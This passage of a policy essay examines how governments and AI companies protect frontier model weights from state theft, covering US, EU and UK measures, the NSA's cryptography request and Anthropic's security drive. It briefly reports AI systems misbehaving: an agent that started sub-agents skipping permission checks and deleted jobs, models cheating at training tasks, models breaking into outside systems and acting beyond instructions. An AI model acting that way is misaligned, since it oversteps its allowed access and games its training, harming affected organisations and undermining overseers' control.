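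A company can sue a thief, as xAI did, but only a state can jail one, impose sanctions or expel diplomats. These penalties work best against people within the state's reach. Ding stood trial in San Francisco, but the five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged in 2014 with hacking American companies did not appear in court. Pressure on governments has had some effect. In 2015, after Washington threatened sanctions, China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer such break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

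The largest companies need money less than other kinds of help, since they already spend billions on computing. The argument for public money is Nevo's point that a company would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Thiergart saw room for both funding and rewards, which could include cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reached a given security level.

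A government can impose binding rules, which no company can do because it can't compel its competitors. Such rules also address the companies' complaint that a careful developer falls behind careless ones, but only among developers the law covers, so an American rule would not slow down a Chinese laboratory.

### What the United States has done

The main measures so far differ in whether they bind companies and in how directly they deal with stolen weights.

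| Measure | Date | Binding on companies? | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code on the cyber security of AI | January 2025 | No | Covers models among the assets to protect |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No, it directs federal agencies | In general terms |
| EU AI Act, duties for the riskiest general models | August 2025 | Yes | Yes, at an "adequate" level |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | Yes | Companies must publish their approach |
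| US executive order and testing framework | June and August 2026 | No | Theft is among the order's concerns, but the framework is unpublished |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Not among its four layers of control |

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closest to what Amodei had requested four months earlier. It directed the defence and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the plan's main tools against foreign adversaries.

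The plan also called for standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but these centres were meant for military and intelligence work. The plan set no minimum level of protection for companies' model weights, so a company could meet the standards for its government customers and still keep its newest model somewhere less secure.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The next year, it and allied agencies published advice that included keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted store. CAISI works with companies under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. In 2025, CAISI's testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and OpenAI fixed them. Government testers can evidently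 find problems that a company has missed, but these flaws endangered users rather than the weights.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a broader purpose. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its aim of protecting American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but much of the order concerns the harm models might do to other people's computers. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

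The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). That could apply to a gang that stole model weights with an AI hacking tool, but it would do less about an engineer who copied them without using AI.

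The framework that followed in August lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) says it includes requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. These requirements might cover only how testers handle a submitted model, or also how the company guards its own copies. The administration had still not released the framework in October, so the public could not check which. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system.

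Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which speaks for xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these covers theft of model weights. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

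The companies later agreed to dates. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

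The accord may still help protect weights indirectly. It asks companies to stop their models from hacking into other systems, and some barriers that contain a model, such as limits on outgoing data, also slow a thief copying its weights. Thiergart makes a similar connection when she recommends treating AI models as a new kind of insider threat. An auditor who tested those barriers would learn something about the company's defences against theft, even though the accord doesn't require a judgement on them.

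Congress could make security compulsory. In early December 2026, Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* described three main proposals, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If the regulator treated poorly guarded models as dangerous, it could use that power to put strong pressure on companies to improve their security.

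The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a spy can steal the model as soon as training ends, or earlier. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a weakness before release.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft. It doesn't prescribe a level of security, so a company can comply by accurately describing modest defences.

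### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than the US federal government in legally requiring companies to secure model weights. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce this with fines from August 2026.

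A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Each signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing, as well as insiders. On a plain reading, that covers the engineers with access whom Anthropic leaves out of its own standard. Each company decides for itself which other attackers to expect, including whether to expect states. The code also exempts any model less capable than one already free to download, since protecting it would achieve little.

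OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act applies to Meta anyway. European law requires protection without providing much of the help companies say they need. The Commission can fine a company for weak defences, but it has no intelligence service to warn the company about an attack.

Britain does have such services, and relies mostly on advice. Under its January 2025 code, developers should identify and protect their assets, including models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, which is different from testing whether someone could steal them. The National Security Act 2023 also makes it a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The offence could cover training methods as well as weights, and it matters most for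 Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Conner asked whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could lose access to models made in the United States.

### The NSA and the companies' cryptography research

In 2026 American officials became worried that mathematical work done by AI models, and not only the models' weights, could be stolen. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

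On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and wanted any further work to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

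Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and "tightened security around our most capable models". They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

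The reported request made sense as a precaution against theft, because a mathematical weakness, like a short training method, is best protected by limiting who knows it. The case for stopping the research altogether depends on how soon others would find the weaknesses on their own. A pause mainly delays defenders if a rival is months away from finding them, but the delay may be worthwhile if stealing the work would save the rival years.

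The request would also have given the NSA a say in who looks for weaknesses in codes. A code-breaking agency can have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. But the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption, and did so sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against suspecting it of secrecy here. VandeHei thought the officials and companies had handled the matter well.

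He nevertheless compared the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime", reporting that the agency sometimes holds up unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Yet the June order expressly disclaims any power to create licences or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A company that relies on the NSA for warnings about spies may still find it hard to refuse the agency's requests, even if it is legally free to do so.

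### Objections to state help

Government agencies have often failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish mentioned breaches of the NSA and the FBI, and described one at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal staffing agency. Chinese hackers took 22 million records, including clearance forms that listed people's debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its officers' files elsewhere, but their absence from the stolen database helped to expose those who were posing as diplomats.

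If AI engineers needed clearances, the government would have to keep similar files on them, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. Ladish accepted that handing the whole problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster". He wanted a partnership in which companies contributed defenders and knowledge of AI, and the government contributed attackers and experience with spies.

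The risk also depends on the kind of help. An agency can warn a company, prosecute a thief or enforce a standard without holding the company's weights. Testing is riskier if the agency takes a copy of the model, because thieves then have another place to steal it from. The agency can avoid this added risk by testing the model on the company's machines.

Clearances raise another problem, because foreign citizens generally can't get them. Thiergart had the impression, from dealing with the companies, that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not American citizens, and that some are irreplaceable in their posts. She also thought the clearance process was too slow for the industry. A company that restricted its most important work to cleared staff might lose more from people leaving for rivals than it would have lost to spies.

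She proposed a new kind of vetting for anyone who wants to work for the American side and can meet the requirements. Another option is to clear only the few security staff who need to read intelligence, not the researchers. Both would be less strict than a full clearance but better than relying on references.

Critics also fear that public help will become a subsidy. Cheaper electricity is worth a lot to a company that runs data centres, and the company might receive it as a reward for security it would have bought anyway. A government could reduce this waste by rewarding only SL4 or SL5, and only after independent testers had confirmed the level. It could instead require the security and let the companies pay for it, as Neuberger prefers.

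State direction is harder to guard against. Ladish said he was "quite worried" about a government gaining sole control of such a powerful technology and wanted ways to hold it to account, but he saw no alternative to involving the state. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work, provided that companies collaborated with the government and others. Either way, accountability is difficult while the administration keeps its testing framework and its decisions about particular models secret.

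Ladish's argument for security is also an argument for concentrating AI development in fewer places. More companies mean more places to attack, and some will always be weaker than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to theft in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model is about 41 per cent. Moving all the work into one well-guarded project might lower that risk, and Ladish mentioned partial nationalisation as a possibility. But whoever ran the project would have the sole control that he fears, and a spy who got in could take everything at once.

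## Whether companies act as if they believed their own warnings

An executive can warn that a state could steal the company's models without the company spending anything, whereas guarding the models costs money and slows research. A company's actions are therefore better evidence of what it believes than its executives' statements. Ordinary security measures are weaker evidence, because any technology company tries to keep its secrets from competitors. The strongest evidence comes from measures that mainly make sense against spies and from those that slow the company's progress on its models.

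### Former spies and restricted rooms

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices, and its public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules.

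At OpenAI, a "tent" can also mean the people allowed to know about a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on o1, the company's first reasoning model, had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Restricting conversation in this way is sensible when someone could explain a method in a sentence.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that most technology companies did little to stop someone from leaving with a model on a thumb drive. Meta now seems to be trying harder to prevent this. It keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta gives some of its models away, so these restrictions presumably protect unreleased models and training methods.

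Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It makes no promises in its security standard about employees with access to the systems that process weights, so here the company does more than it promises. In the filing that preceded its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they joined. The remark about false identities is more informative than most risk factors because it describes something that has already happened.

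These measures suggest that the companies take spies seriously, but they cost little compared with the billions that companies spend on computing. Former intelligence officers can also look for employees who leak to journalists, and a retired general can also help a company win government contracts. Anthropic's national security advisory council is even weaker evidence. Its members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, but Anthropic announced in 2025 that the council would help governments use AI, which is also a way to find customers.

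### What the technical controls should stop

The controls that Anthropic published in February 2026 each deal with a particular step in a theft. Limits on outgoing data apply after an intruder has reached the weights and still has to copy out several terabytes. Approval by a second employee applies earlier, and stops an engineer acting alone, or a thief with one person's stolen login, from getting access to the weights. Another control rejects sensitive commands from outside approved networks, so a thief can't use a stolen login to send them from his own computer.

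Attackers can also get around each control. Two corrupt employees can approve each other's requests, and a thief who has taken over an approved laptop is already on an approved network. This is why Anthropic uses several controls together.

OpenAI lists similar measures. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and restricting outgoing connections. A list of controls is modest evidence that a company believes its own warnings, because large companies use many of the same controls to protect ordinary secrets.

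In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a more demanding effort, a company-wide drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic described the drive that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had concluded that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses". One reason was Mythos, a new model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Another was that Anthropic's staff now used so many autonomous AI agents that the old ways of controlling access no longer worked.

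During the drive, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outgoing traffic. Unlike a limit on transfer speed, a block can stop even a few lines of code from being sent to an unapproved address.

Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had met by early summer.

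### What the effort cost

If each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, an assumed figure, and the drive lasted three months, their time cost about $37.5 million. That is roughly a quarter of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost, and less than half a per cent of the $10 billion a year that Ladish's guess about SL5 implies for a company with a $30 billion AI budget.

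The calculation leaves out Anthropic's permanent security staff, its equipment, and the sales it may have lost by postponing features, so it greatly understates total security spending. It does show that the drive, although disruptive, was far smaller than what Ladish thought a company would need to stop a top state.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running them. The monitoring is mainly meant to catch models that misbehave, though it also looks for data theft, among other things. OpenAI is evidently willing to devote substantial computing to security when it fears its own models, but the figure is little evidence of what resources it would commit to keeping spies out.

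### The goals Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now requires it to publish a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals and target dates. The table combines the security goals in Anthropic (2026) with the older ones in *Previous goals* (2026), as they stood on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
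| Plan a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of ordinary security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and broader since October |

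Anthropic postponed work on the extreme-security environment so that staff could make ordinary improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. The choice is defensible because a thief will use the easiest way in. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had tested some of its work in prototype isolated environments to find out how much they slowed people down, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. Such tests could show whether Karnofsky is right that strong security and fast research are incompatible.

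The other moonshot, the prototype that checks answers, deals with sabotage rather than theft. It could reveal that an intruder had replaced or altered a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one. Anthropic also considered a project to identify its most valuable training methods and find ways to protect them better, but did not choose it, although a year earlier Amodei had publicly valued some of those methods at $100 million. The company may protect them in other ways, since it has long restricted who can know about them.

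One incident shows why the unfinished work on central records matters. According to the blogger's review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, so they might not have noticed an agent that had copied something instead. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably stop agents from skipping the checks, but in August its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

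The dates are also hard to reconcile with the company's own forecast. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, months before the roadmap's July 2027 deadline for the ordinary improvements that fix basic security weaknesses. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to protect a model that could speed up AI progress that much against states before releasing it.

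### Which of the 2026 pauses concerned theft

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their models in 2026, often citing "security". Most of the pauses concerned keeping a model from breaking into other people's systems, rather than keeping thieves out.

| Pause or delay | Main reason | Evidence about theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Models were learning to cheat at the tasks | No |
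| Anthropic halts most new product features, from April | Defences were falling behind the threats | Yes |
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks, announced in August | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a new one might be a dangerous hacker | No |
| Anthropic pauses some hacking tests and training, August | Its models had entered real companies' systems | No |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September | AI agents had exceeded their instructions | No |
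| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model sometimes acted without authorisation | No |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November to January | Security of the weights, and the model's behaviour | Partly |

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) is about a model that had become more persistent but did not reliably stay within its instructions. The headline could easily be misread as evidence about espionage. Delaying the release would have done little to prevent theft, because the weights already existed.

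OpenAI's response may still have made theft harder. The company reduced standing privileges, separated risky work from the internet and improved its security logs, all of which would also hinder an intruder. It wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This suggests that OpenAI will sometimes accept major expense and delay for security, though here it was responding to the escape of its own models.

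Anthropic's delay is different because the company named theft as one of its reasons. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). More than 100 technical employees moved from work on new capabilities to other projects, but some of those projects concern alignment (making models behave as intended), so only part of that effort can count towards security.

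According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic "undertook it proactively". Delaying training does more against theft than delaying a release, because nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained yet.

The six-week pause set Anthropic back, but only slightly. If the computing needed to train a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, six weeks of progress makes training about 1.17 times more efficient. Anthropic therefore gave up roughly the lead that one small training secret provides, and probably less, since its researchers could keep improving their methods before the run began. Karnofsky thought that protection against states would require a pause of potentially years, so six weeks can't be expected to provide it.

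### Evidence that points the other way

Anthropic kept developing stronger models while admitting that it could not protect them from states. When it made that admission in February 2026, Mythos Preview was already in training, but the company did not begin its hardening drive until April. For about two months or more, Anthropic held the weights of a model it considered a target for well-resourced attackers without the defences it later decided it needed. The company also told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Any strong model among them adds another set of weights to guard.

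Anthropic then released a successor widely. It lets only invited organisations use Mythos 5, because the model is so good at hacking. But the blogger points out in the review that Fable 5, which is generally available, has identical weights and differs only in having more filters. Those filters work on customers who go through Anthropic's service, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters and would in effect have Mythos 5. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore depends on how well Anthropic guards the weights of Fable 5.

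In February Anthropic concluded that its work did more good than harm, because staying in business lets it do safety research and inform the public about AI. A company can believe that a state could steal its model and still think the benefits of building it outweigh that risk. Continued training is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe its warnings, but it does show that the risk of theft has rarely been enough to stop the company from training models.

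The number of places that hold the weights is also growing. Anthropic serves Claude through three cloud companies, and by October it was also building up its own data centres. It then expanded its roadmap to include goals for physical security and for the machines' underlying software. These data centres could eventually reduce its dependence on other companies' staff, which worried Habryka, though in the meantime they give it more places to defend. A company whose main aim was to prevent theft would keep its strongest model in as few places as possible, but Anthropic needs the extra capacity to serve its customers.

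Anthropic also loosened its written commitments as its models became more capable. In 2025 it excluded more insiders from the threats it promised to protect against, and in 2026 it turned its promise to protect against states into a recommendation. The roadmap restores some of the pressure those commitments put on the company, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that it contains "public goals" rather than commitments. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to explain why but can still train and release models.

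Some evidence suggests that binding requirements worked better. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic began putting ASL-3 safeguards in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. Anthropic expected that a future model soon would, and it could not have released that model without them. The company credits the old policy with helping to get this work done, and hopes the roadmap will have the same effect without the same penalty.

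### The lead and the thief

The companies' main defence is that if one stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that companies should slow down enough to be safe without stopping. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

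Theft is a particular problem for this defence because it could erase the lead. Anthropic's staying in front helps against theft only if Anthropic guards the leading model better than whichever company would replace it. The reviews that the Financial Times described rated Anthropic and OpenAI about the same, which gives this part of the argument little support. Anthropic could still be right to continue for other reasons, such as its safety research.

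In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that a pause is undesirable and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible. He says a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland is mainly worried about losing control of AI, but a pause would also give those defending against theft time to catch up. He agrees with Amodei that the United States shouldn't let China win a race, but they disagree about whether to try pausing first.

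Amodei also defends staying in the lead by saying that good practices spread to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But as he told Patel in 2023, secrecy makes it hard for companies to compete over security in this way. Published controls and roadmaps help a little, though recruits still can't tell whether the controls work.

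### Conduct that would tell belief from convenience

The argument about rivals justifies skipping only those security measures that would make a company lose its lead. Anthropic carried out much of its hardening drive in about three months and remained one of the leading developers, so competition can't easily explain why it waited until April 2026 to block outgoing traffic by default, when Amodei had said in 2023 that a determined state attacker would succeed. In the company's favour, it started the drive on its own initiative, before its models' break-ins became public and before the Financial Times reported its rating.

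Support for binding rules is another test. A company that used competition only as an excuse would have reason to resist a law that made every rival take the same precautions, because the law would remove the excuse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposed framework includes security requirements for model weights and gives the government power to block risky models. How much this proves depends on the level of security required, since Anthropic would spend nothing extra to meet a rule it already satisfied but would have to spend heavily to reach SL4 by a fixed date.

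Commercial choices could show just as much about whether companies believe their own warnings. Anthropic could keep its strongest model out of data centres that did not meet a stated security level, even if that meant turning customers away. OpenAI could say which attackers its defences should stop, and let an outside team with access to its systems check whether they do. Neither step would require a company to stop training models.

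Anthropic's delayed training run will soon test whether the company acts on its warnings. The company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Extending it over the security of the weights would cost the company money, and so would be evidence that it means what it says. A start on schedule will be harder to interpret unless Anthropic has stated beforehand what its defences must achieve and let someone outside the company check them.
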